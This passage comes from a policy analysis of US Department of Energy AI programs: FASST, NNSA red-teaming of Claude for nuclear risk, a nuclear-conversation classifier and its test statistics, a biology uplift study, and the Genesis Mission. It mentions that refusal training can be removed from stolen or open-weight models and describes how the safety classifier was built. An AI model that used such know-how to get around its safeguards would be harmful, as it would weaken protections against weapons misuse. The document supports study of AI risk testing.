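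FASST's own documents support this criticism. Stevens introduced foundation models with the example of GPT-4, which he said had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and later showed far smaller models that predict the structure of materials and molecules. The Senate bill defined a foundation model as having at least "tens of billions of parameters," which would have excluded AuroraGPT's 7-billion-parameter model. The model also had to be good at tasks that could seriously threaten national security, or be easy to modify to become good at them. Many useful models of weather or materials would not have met this second requirement.

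FASST's supporters had a partial answer. Fu had said from the start that the program was more about specialized scientific models than general ones. Stevens told his audience that DOE should not limit itself to foundation models, since advanced AI systems often combine several tools. Both replies suggest a flexible program that would use whatever size of model suited the job. That is a reasonable way to do research, but Congress could not tell from these replies what $12 billion would buy.

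Stevens and Fu explained more directly why companies could not do the work. Stevens said the laboratories had asked companies, and "they can't afford to do it." This was an overstatement, since two of the scientific models in his slides came from Microsoft, and DOE's example of early success, a battery material that needs 70 percent less lithium, came from a partnership with Microsoft. Fu made the more defensible argument that companies will choose the scientific problems that interest them, and that these will not include much of DOE's weapons work or its less profitable basic research.

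Manchin argued that using the existing laboratories would cost less than starting from scratch, according to Utility Dive. DOE already had the buildings, the data and many of the experts, but it would have had to pay for the largest items in Stevens's plan, which were new computers and 2,000 additional staff.

### Why Congress never funded FASST

Timing explains much of FASST's failure in Congress. DOE announced the program two months after sending Congress the 2025 budget request, so the request contained no line for it. Stevens's plan started in fiscal year 2026, and President Trump's administration wrote that year's budget request. The Senate committee approved the authorization bill after the November election, when only a few weeks of the session remained and the bill's main sponsor was about to retire. Even a more popular bill could easily have failed with so little time left.

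Funding was the other documented obstacle. The Senate committee removed the $2.4 billion before approving the bill, and the House bill would have authorized at most an eighth of that amount in any year. Even an authorization would not have guaranteed funds. DOE's 2025 request for the Office of Science was still below the level Congress had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

The bill does not state the committee's reasons for removing the money. Members may have objected to the cost, or the sponsors may have given up the figure to win votes for the rest. The second explanation is a guess, though it is consistent with the survival of the centers and the hiring target.

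There is little sign that lawmakers rejected FASST because its plan was vague, though they might well have hesitated to approve $12 billion for a program with no published cost estimate and no settled definition of its main product. Davidson (2024) reports in *Senators question DOE on AI, data center energy use* that at a Senate hearing with Fu in September 2024, members pressed DOE on global competition in AI and the strain on the power grid, and some were especially interested in permits. Both committees that voted on an AI bill approved it.

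Partisanship is a weak explanation for what happened to the proposal in 2024, since the Senate bill had a Republican sponsor and Republicans controlled the House committee. It may have mattered more afterwards. The new administration had little reason to keep the name of a Biden program, and President Trump revoked the order that had given DOE its mandate on AI. His 2026 budget request still listed AI among the areas to protect, even as it proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.148 billion, according to Hill Heat (2025). In December 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million for AI under the Genesis Mission.

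## Testing companies' AI models for security risk and scientific use

While Congress was considering FASST, DOE was already testing private companies' AI models. NNSA checked whether a chatbot could help someone make a nuclear weapon, and Los Alamos planned to measure how much a model could help people do laboratory biology. In early 2025, about 1,500 scientists spent a day trying commercial models on their own research problems. The companies supplied the models, so the work cost far less than FASST would have. It also meant that the department was evaluating products its own laboratories were starting to use.

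### Why nuclear tests need the laboratories

An AI company can hire biologists or security engineers to check its models for dangerous answers in their fields, but it can't easily do the same for nuclear weapons. The people who can tell a workable design from a plausible mistake mostly work at the weapons laboratories, and they can't explain their judgment to outsiders under the terms of their security clearances. Even confirming that an answer is right could reveal a secret. A list of test questions is also sensitive, because it would show which steps the experts consider difficult.

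The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapon design regardless of who produces it, so a model's answer could be classified even if the model was trained only on public text.

A chatbot normally sends every question a user types to its developer's servers. Testers who want to ask secret questions therefore need a copy of the model on a system the government has approved for secret material. For NNSA's tests of Claude, Anthropic's model, the company used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare the model for government use, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

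### An order, an agreement and a memorandum

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave DOE 270 days to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models. The tools had to assess nuclear, biological and chemical threats, threats to infrastructure and energy security, and the abilities that models were expected to have soon. DOE also had to develop guardrails to reduce the risks. A separate section required companies to report the results of their own safety tests on the largest models.

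In summer 2024, DOE and the Commerce Department divided the testing between them. Commerce had recently set up the US AI Safety Institute within its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table shows what each agency was to test for. It is based on the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), except for the National Security Agency's role, which comes from an October 2024 presidential memorandum.

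| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, DOE also tests | DOE tests |
| Cyberattacks | Commerce leads | National Security Agency |
| Models acting autonomously or escaping control | Commerce leads | No agency named |

Commerce was also to negotiate with the companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. The agreement was not legally binding and provided no money, and either side could leave with 30 days' notice.

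In its October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, the White House gave NNSA 120 days to try to build a system for quickly testing AI models for nuclear risks, using classified weapons data where necessary. The system would include automated tests, an interface for red-teaming (in which experts try to make a model misbehave), and the technical and legal means to move a company's model onto government machines. Within 180 days, NNSA had to be able to finish a first evaluation of a leading model no more than 30 days after receiving it.

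NNSA was to test models as the companies supplied them and, where appropriate, after further training meant to bring out more of their abilities. The second test matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still have the knowledge to answer. Someone who stole a model, or downloaded an open-weight one, could train the refusals away.

DOE also had to send the president a yearly report that summarized its findings, recommended any corrective action and judged whether the test methods were good enough. It had to set up a pilot project for chemical and biological threats, with facilities for classified tests.

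All of these deadlines fell after President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He revoked the 2023 order that day, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), which ended the companies' duty to report their test results. The 2024 memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, so NNSA's instructions to test models lasted another 17 months, but they did not require companies to provide their models.

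### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to coordinate the agencies' work. The first members came from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Ten of DOE's national laboratories joined, including Pacific Northwest (PNNL, 2024). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members would jointly develop new test methods, assess risks and conduct red-teaming.

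The taskforce helped agencies coordinate their requests for access to new AI models. An expert on pathogens at one agency and an expert on network attacks at another might each want to test the same model in the few weeks before its release, and a company is more likely to cooperate with one organized request than with six separate ones.

The Trump administration kept the taskforce. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which still leads TRAINS.

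### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic and NNSA began working together in April 2024, half a year before the memorandum. NNSA staff spent about a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. One pilot, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the testers' findings but told Axios it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

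The partners then built a classifier, a separate AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels those about nuclear topics as concerning or harmless. Anthropic describes a process with four stages:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
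2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA provided, Anthropic generated a set of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the test.

Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA did not have to reveal weapons data and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

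In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the makeup of the test. If a share p of the prompts were concerning, the only errors were the 5.2 percent of them that the classifier missed, so

0.052 × p = 1 − 0.962, which gives p ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the 300 prompts were concerning, so only about 80 were harmless. Having no false alarms on those 80 is encouraging, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent.

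Real traffic also contains a much smaller share of dangerous conversations. Suppose that one in every 1,000 nuclear conversations is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false. These rates are invented, but they show why a test made up mostly of concerning prompts is a poor measure of how many innocent users a classifier will flag.

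The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a portion of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. That was a fair blind test, although Anthropic's staff are not weapons designers trying to avoid detection. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

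Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, calls the effort "security theater." Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is unnecessary.

The argument holds for stolen secrets, but a model might still help by collecting scattered public facts or finding a mistake in someone's calculation. NNSA's testers could measure how much Claude could help in these ways, but their findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier guards against a serious danger or a negligible one. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That would not help with open-weight models, which people can run on their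 own machines without any classifier.

### OpenAI and Los Alamos on biology

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of biological risk in July 2024. They wanted to test GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, while people used it for real laboratory work. Most earlier tests had asked models written questions about biology. The partners chose practical work because people who know the theory may still fail in the laboratory by holding a tool wrongly or misreading a result, and a model that can see and speak might be able to correct them. OpenAI names the laboratory's Bioscience Division as its partner, and a new Los Alamos group for assessing AI risks was to lead the laboratory's side.

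The participants were to carry out a safe procedure of standard laboratory tasks, which stood in for more dangerous work, and solve any problems that arose. The researchers would measure "uplift," the improvement in how many tasks people completed and how accurately they did them with the model's help. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a test of experts, but Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reports that the first experiment would involve someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology.

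If the study found a large uplift among novices, that would mean a model could give more people basic skills. A large uplift among experts would suggest that a model could help people who are already the most capable, which may be a bigger concern for advanced weapons.

Uplift is also hard to measure precisely. Suppose half of the participants succeed without AI and 70 percent succeed with it. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A small study can easily miss a real effect, but each additional participant needs bench space, materials and supervision. The 2024 announcements do not give the planned number of participants.

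The design could be described publicly because the tasks were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, whereas NNSA could not describe the design of its nuclear-risk tests. However, completing a routine procedure does not prove that the same person could complete a dangerous one.

### The AI Jam of February 2025

The laboratories' largest test of commercial models was the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam on February 28, 2025, where about 1,500 scientists tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic to assess their usefulness. According to Berkeley Lab, which hosted about 200 of them, nine laboratories took part: Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Princeton Plasma Physics. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) reports that Sandia staff joined the session in New Mexico, where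 Los Alamos and Sandia together had nearly 250 participants.

Participants each brought a hard problem from their own field. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, after an introduction to the models, they spent the rest of the session recording their questions, the model's answers and the quality of those answers. The organizers wanted an early estimate of how useful reasoning models could be for science and national security. Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* says later sessions would include models from other companies.

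One count of the results gives more than 2,800 problems and over 15,000 assessed answers. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* gives higher totals, more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts, possibly because participants did not assess the answer to every prompt. By either count, participants entered about five prompts per problem, so most of the records probably show a scientist refining a request or checking a reply rather than asking a single exam question.

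Some of the most useful results were the judgments of individual scientists. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *It's Time to Jam*, one scientist describes a promising script that still needed refinement and testing on artificial and real data. Another, Dean Hidas, who works on the laboratory's X-ray source, found the models "very capable of writing code to create useful tools" and then tested their reasoning with increasingly difficult math problems.

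Records like these can show failures that a specialist notices but an ordinary benchmark would miss. They also give test designers thousands of realistic problems, and Argonne's EAIRA project includes such events among its four evaluation methods. But the records cannot provide a reliable success rate, because the scientists volunteered, chose their own problems and graded the answers themselves. Scientists curious about AI may pick tasks that suit it, while skeptics may pick tasks meant to make it fail. Collecting more answers in the same way would not remove these biases, although 15,000 answers to randomly chosen problems would give a success rate with a sampling error of about one percentage point.

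The event also did not measure whether the models saved time. To measure that, the organizers would have needed to assign similar tasks at random to scientists with and without a model and compare the results. The scientists tried the models for only one day, so their records can't show whether a promising idea later worked in an experiment.

The terms for using the data allowed the participating AI companies to train their models on the final collection of questions and answers (Argonne National Laboratory, 2025). Once a company has done so, the same questions are a poor test of its later models, which may have memorized the answers. Nobody could share the data beyond the participating laboratories and companies, so outside researchers cannot check the results for themselves. For a period after the event, the laboratories and companies also had to review any publication based on the data,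 though this did not give them a veto.

The exchange may still have been worthwhile for DOE. Its scientists got to use the latest models for a day, and the companies got expert examples that would be expensive to buy. A better arrangement would have kept a randomly chosen fifth of the problems out of the training data for later tests.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

A month before the AI Jam, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. OpenAI says the purpose is to apply its most advanced models to difficult scientific and national problems.

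Because the model ran on Los Alamos's own machine, Venado, scientists did not have to send their questions off site to use it, as they usually would with a company's model. In return, the laboratory had to protect the model's parameters, OpenAI's most valuable property. Venado has Nvidia chips, so installing the model there probably took much less adaptation than moving a model to Frontier would have. But the laboratories could not study how the model had acquired its knowledge unless OpenAI shared its training data.

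### Judging a supplier

DOE had a stake in the success of the companies whose models it tested. By early 2026, Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 staff, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). NNSA, which tested Claude for nuclear risk, also oversees Livermore, so a harsh finding could have disrupted work at its own laboratory. An agency that needs a company's permission to test a model also has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

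The conflict of interest is real, but it is probably milder in testing for nuclear risk than in testing for scientific usefulness. The National Nuclear Security Administration's main job is to keep weapons knowledge from spreading, so it would have little to gain from ignoring a model that reveals it. The agency also uses the models, which gives it a strong reason to learn about their faults. There is no obvious replacement, since any other tester would need the same clearances and much the same experts. But many universities could test the models' ordinary scientific performance if they had the data.

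Secrecy is the more serious objection, because it prevents outsiders from judging how well NNSA handles the conflict. NNSA has good reason to withhold its questions, the models' answers and the exact weaknesses it finds, but it could publish how many models it tested, when it received each one, whether it asked for changes and whether the company made them. The yearly report to the president was to contain much of this, and a public version would reveal little about weapons.

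In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon exposed a different weakness in voluntary testing. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In late February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. NNSA was not involved in the dispute, but a spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

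On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the label and the president's directive, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). DOE posted the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* on its website. In August, Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The article also says the government would probably fight the ruling.

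It is unclear whether NNSA's tests of Claude ever stopped, but they easily could have. A ban on using a company's products makes it harder to test them for danger, even though the public continues to use them. An exemption for safety tests would avoid this problem, and the administration has since allowed for one.

### Testing in 2026

That exemption is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June to replace the 2024 memorandum. The new memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year for purposes including testing and evaluation.

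The new memorandum's public text has no counterpart to NNSA's detailed instructions on nuclear testing, but a classified annex due within 90 days may contain one. Under the public text, the Secretary of Defense, acting through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence are responsible for standardizing tests of AI for national security. DOE shares responsibility for helping companies protect their models from theft and copying, which can include joint red-team exercises, and must develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission.

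The emphasis has moved from what information a stranger could get from a model to whether the government can rely on it. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system that national security staff depend on. A model installed on a government machine such as Venado meets that requirement more easily than one that runs on a company's servers.

Cybersecurity has also become a higher priority. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (June 2, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. These lead agencies, which do not include DOE, also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

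The laboratories still take part in testing through TRAINS, a taskforce that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. That year the leading American AI companies agreed to submit new models to the taskforce before release, for tests focused on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The 2024 agreement that made DOE the lead tester for nuclear risk runs until August 2029 unless one side withdraws. It named Helena Fu, then the director of CET, as DOE's coordinator, but DOE has since removed CET as its lead office on AI.

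In April 2026, DOE's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore opened Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that help plan and run the power grid, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Anthropic is one of several companies with partnership agreements under the Genesis Mission, and in describing its partnership it lists the nuclear classifier among its past projects with DOE.

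## What the Genesis Mission took over, changed and dropped

Most parts of the Genesis Mission existed in some form before President Trump signed the order in November 2025. Any AI-for-science program needs data, computers and models, so resemblance alone does not prove that a new part grew out of an old one. The table therefore lists more specific links: the same people, wording, money or equipment.

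| Earlier work | Genesis counterpart | People | Wording | Money | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASST's four pillars | American Science and Security Platform | Stevens helps lead it | Similar division of work | None, since Congress never funded FASST | Laboratories' existing machines |
| AuroraGPT | Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) | Argonne runs both | ModCon's call cites the 2020 and 2023 laboratory reports | New money, under a 2025 law | Argonne's computing center |
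| Integrated Research Infrastructure | American Science Cloud | Same computing centers | DOE says it "builds on" the older program | New $40 million award | Same network and computers |
| Exascale purchases | Solstice, Equinox, Lux, Discovery | Argonne and Oak Ridge | Discovery keeps the old project numbering | Company partnerships for three of the four | New machines |
| Town hall topics | 26 challenges | Laboratory staff | Most fields match | Mostly regular research budgets | Same instruments |
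| Risk tests of companies' models | ModCon's safety and security team | No documented link | Little overlap | Separate | Separate |

### FASST and the new platform

The mission has five technical teams, according to *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*, a talk by a Sandia specialist who co-leads the data team (Grisham, 2026). Four cover the same areas as FASST's pillars of data, computing, models and applications, and the fifth handles partnerships.

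The mission's leadership is better evidence of what it kept and changed than its structure is. Stevens, who outlined FASST's targets in 2024, is the deputy technical director. Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore, first author of the 2025 paper on predicting fusion ignition, is the director. Of the 17 people on Grisham's leadership list, 9 work at the three weapons laboratories. All three organizers of the 2019 town halls came from civilian laboratories, so the weapons side now has much more influence.

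The teams are building the American Science and Security Platform, where, roughly, a scientist would type a request in plain language, one AI agent would find relevant data and papers, and another would propose a hypothesis. Others would set up a simulation, design an experiment or send instructions to an automated laboratory, and another would analyze the results. The language models behind these agents can run in a company's cloud or on a laboratory's own machine. The data team also wants to store the agents' reasoning, along with any corrections, to improve the models later.

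In 2020 the Secretary of Energy's advisers wanted a central home for DOE's data, and AITO's director objected to so much centralization. The platform is closer to her view. Each laboratory or facility keeps its data and controls access, but must meet common standards to join. At a minimum, each must supply a catalog entry that software can read. A "data card" explains a dataset's background and contents, and the best datasets also get a longer sheet on their limits, written mainly by people who know the data. Grisham's list of unsolved problems includes data-use agreements, rules for what agents may see, and "mosaic effects," in which harmless records reveal a secret when combined.

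The mission did not adopt Stevens's plan for DOE to build 11 large models. Its models team combines companies' most capable models with specialized ones from the laboratories, which is close to what Lockwood had recommended. The mission also began without the eight research centers and 500 new researchers in the Senate's FASST bill.

### The 2025 budget law and ModCon

Congress provided some of the mission's money before the mission existed. Section 50404 of the July 2025 budget law required DOE to work with companies to prepare its scientific data for AI and to develop "self-improving" models for science and engineering. The law provided $150 million for this work and another $115 million for AI at NNSA, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). The $265 million total is about a ninth of what the original Senate bill would have authorized for FASST in a single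 year.

On August 22, DOE invited laboratories to propose how they would run ModCon and gave them 24 days to apply. The call, the Department of Energy's *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025), offered up to $30 million over two years, and Argonne won the full amount. The call's reference list includes the laboratories' 2020 and 2023 reports on AI but no document about FASST. This is the clearest written link between the town halls and the mission, since DOE used the laboratories' older plans to explain what it wanted under a new law.

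ModCon resembles AuroraGPT more in its location and subject than in its product. Instead of a series of language models, it makes tools that many model-building teams can share, including software that prepares data or connects a language model to a scientific one. The call also required three support teams:

- **Data brokers** set common standards and match the teams that need data with the instruments that can produce them.
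- **Partnership specialists** work out intellectual property terms with companies.
- **A workflow team** runs experiments to find out where AI actually speeds up research, and turns the findings into training material.

The workflow team could supply what the 2025 AI Jam lacked, a measurement of whether the models saved scientists any time.

On November 13, eleven days before the president's order, DOE asked outsiders how to set up the wider partnership with industry. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) asked whether DOE should adapt general-purpose models to its data, or whether those models would soon improve enough to make custom versions unnecessary. It also asked whether a general model should call a scientific model as a tool or be trained together with it. Stevens and Lockwood had disagreed about closely related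 questions a year earlier, and DOE had evidently not settled them.

### The American Science Cloud

The same section of the law defined the American Science Cloud, but the idea was older. In 2020, DOE proposed an Integrated Research Infrastructure, a national network linking its scientific computing resources, and the Biden administration continued the plan, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025).

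The cloud should give researchers one set of interfaces for logging in, moving data, finding models and starting jobs at many sites. A team could then collect data at one laboratory's X-ray source and analyze it on another's supercomputer without learning two systems. The main additions to the older plan are a catalog of AI models and a framework for running agents.

Of the links in the table between earlier programs and the Genesis Mission, this one is the best documented. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a slide presentation from March, says that the cloud builds on the earlier program. It lists 17 initial infrastructure partners, including ESnet, the network that connects the laboratories, and the computing centers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge leads the work. In GovCIO's *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure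 for Genesis Mission* (2026), she describes both cultural and technical barriers to connecting the laboratories' systems.

### Solstice, Equinox, Lux and Discovery

DOE announced all four machines in October 2025, a month before the order. Discovery, planned for Oak Ridge, continues the exascale line most directly. Its DOE project name, OLCF-6, is the next in the Oak Ridge center's series, and its suppliers, AMD and HPE, also built Frontier.

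The other three break with DOE's usual way of buying computers. AMD is DOE's partner for Lux at Oak Ridge, and Oracle and Nvidia are its partners for Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. Lockwood puts Lux and Equinox at about 10,000 GPUs each, which he calls modest. Solstice, with 100,000, is not modest. If its chips are Nvidia B200s, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, the whole machine would have

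100,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 225 × 10^18

or 225 AI exaflops. Stevens's plan for FASST called for 200 by 2028. A partnership with two companies could therefore supply the computing power that Congress had declined to fund, provided that they build Solstice as announced and scientists get enough of its time.

*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Gil called the gap between what researchers could use and what DOE had "massive." GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued in May 2026 that the mission was making partnerships with industry faster and more flexible.

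### From town hall topics to 26 challenges

The order required DOE to name at least 20 scientific challenges in six areas. DOE published 26 on February 12, 2026, about three weeks late.

Seven of the eight research fields in the 2020 town hall report have a clear successor on the list. The exception is the environment. The list also includes automated laboratories, which many of the 2020 teams had wanted, as a separate challenge. This overlap would be weak evidence by itself, because DOE funds research in these fields under every administration.

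The "AI Lighthouse" projects are a stronger link between the Genesis Mission and earlier DOE work. According to *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory slide deck, parts of DOE submitted 134 ideas for these projects in late 2024. Reviewers chose 33, and merging overlapping ideas left 26. If this is right, work on the list began before President Trump took office. The exact counts need some caution because, according to the deck, an AI agent compiled part of its material from an archive. But Zhang independently reported in February 2026 that DOE was about to publish its "lighthouse challenges," so at least the name survived.

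The call for proposals that March covered 17 of the challenges and added four topics useful to all of them, such as translating old simulation codes and protecting AI systems from attack. NNSA is handling the security challenges separately. DOE also listed ten projects already under way, including a foundation model for fusion and MOAT, which aims to run particle accelerators with AI. A project named MOAT-Core won one of the mission's larger awards in October.

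Climate is the most obvious loss. Weather and climate models were among the laboratories' best AI work, but none of the 17 topics in the call is explicitly about climate. The closest topic is predicting water supplies for energy. The administration's 2027 budget request would also cut DOE's Earth and environmental modeling by 76 percent and redirect the rest to AI and the Genesis Mission, according to the American Institute of Physics.

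### Risk testing

The Genesis Mission has no clear successor to NNSA's tests of companies' models. ModCon has teams for model evaluation and for safety and security, but they support the systems DOE itself builds and uses, rather than checking what members of the public could learn from companies' chatbots.

The mission mostly treats AI as a tool for security work. A later challenge list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, includes detecting nuclear proliferation and tracing nuclear material to its source. A week after the launch, NNSA asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security" that it could use. Testing for misuse continues under DOE's 2024 agreement with the Commerce Department and through the TRAINS taskforce, and NNSA may do more in secret. But the mission gives AI safety research much less prominence than FASST did.

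### Other explanations for the mission

Many parts of the Genesis Mission came from earlier programs, but those programs do not explain why the government combined them in late 2025, after Congress had let FASST expire.

**Competition with China** is the reason officials give most often. Gil warned in April 2026 that the United States must not fall behind China in AI for science (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). But the laboratories had presented AI as an international race in 2023, and senators pressed DOE about global competition in 2024, without producing a funded program. Because the pressure was already there, it cannot explain why one proposal failed and the next went ahead. It is also of little help in deciding how to design a program. Liu quotes Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who expects the advantage to go to the country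 that spreads AI most widely through research and industry. If he is right, training scientists to use AI may help the United States compete more than building another large computer would.

Private investment explains much more of the mission's form. By 2025 companies had better general-purpose models than any laboratory and could build large machines faster. DOE therefore had less reason to train its own frontier models and good reason to seek partners.

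The change of administration explains the presidential order, the new name and probably the missing climate work. DOE's launch announcement, published by Brookhaven National Laboratory, traces the mission to President Trump's AI order of January 2025 and his AI Action Plan. Administrations prefer to credit their own policies, however, and insideHPC called the mission a rare case of continuity from Trump to Biden and back. Holland & Knight (2025) points to another source, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had recommended joining the laboratories' data and computers in a single platform, so the idea may not have been DOE's alone.

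Before joining DOE, Gil directed IBM Research, where he oversaw work on AI, quantum computing and semiconductors (Nuwer, 2026, *Darío Gil*). Quantum science and semiconductors are two of the six areas in the order. He considers the Exascale Computing Project successful but has criticized it for centering too much on DOE's computing office and too little on physics, chemistry and biology. The March call involved six DOE offices, which fits that view. Gil shaped how the mission's pieces fit together, but he could not have originated ModCon or the American Science Cloud, because DOE had opened the competitions for both before the Senate confirmed him in September 2025.

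### What was new

The Genesis Mission has the president's backing, whereas FASST was backed by a deputy secretary. The president's order, published in the Federal Register, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Presidential backing also brought in other agencies. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported federal commitments from over 15 agencies, while FedScoop counted 20. The $5 billion total is a poor measure of new funding because a "commitment" can include money an agency already planned to spend.

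Companies have a larger role than in any earlier DOE AI program. DOE signed initial agreements with 24 of them in December 2025. Lockwood reports that proposals under the March call essentially had to include an industry partner, with a legally binding letter of commitment, and he finds it unclear what the companies gain. ModCon must support proprietary models and data as well as open ones. This may conflict with what Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science* the day after the launch. McKenzie reported their view that AI results need data, methods and code open to public scrutiny.

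The order gave DOE only months to make decisions that its offices had discussed for years. The department had to list challenges and computers, choose its first datasets within 120 days, and review its automated laboratories within 240 days.

The goal of doubling scientific productivity within a decade, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year, is also new and hard to check. Gil told Congress that he would judge the mission by its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models, and whether scientists adopt them. These criteria cover the tools and their use but don't measure scientific output.

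Gil also told Congress that AI can be 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, which makes a doubling sound timid. The two figures are compatible because research has many steps. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If simulation takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 1,000 times faster, the project finishes only about twice as fast, because the experiments and analysis take as long as before. This is a good argument for the mission's emphasis on automated laboratories, which could shorten the other half.

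### Projects and money in late 2026

DOE chose the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years, four times the maximum DOE had advertised for a single award.

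In October the department added 12 large Phase II awards totaling $159 million and six small Phase I awards. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the two announcements. The new projects range from a digital copy of a fusion device to tools for designing enzymes. DOE's pages have used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI since September 2026.

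The full value of the selected projects exceeds the $293 million in the original call. It would be about $360 million even if all the other projects received only the $500,000 minimum for Phase I. Some of that must come from later budgets or other sources, and DOE can still cancel a selection before it signs an award.

It is too early to expect scientific results. Phase I teams have nine months to show that AI gives them a measurable advantage, and a decision on whether they may seek a larger award comes after about six months. The first teams were selected less than five months ago.

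### The dispute over diverted research money

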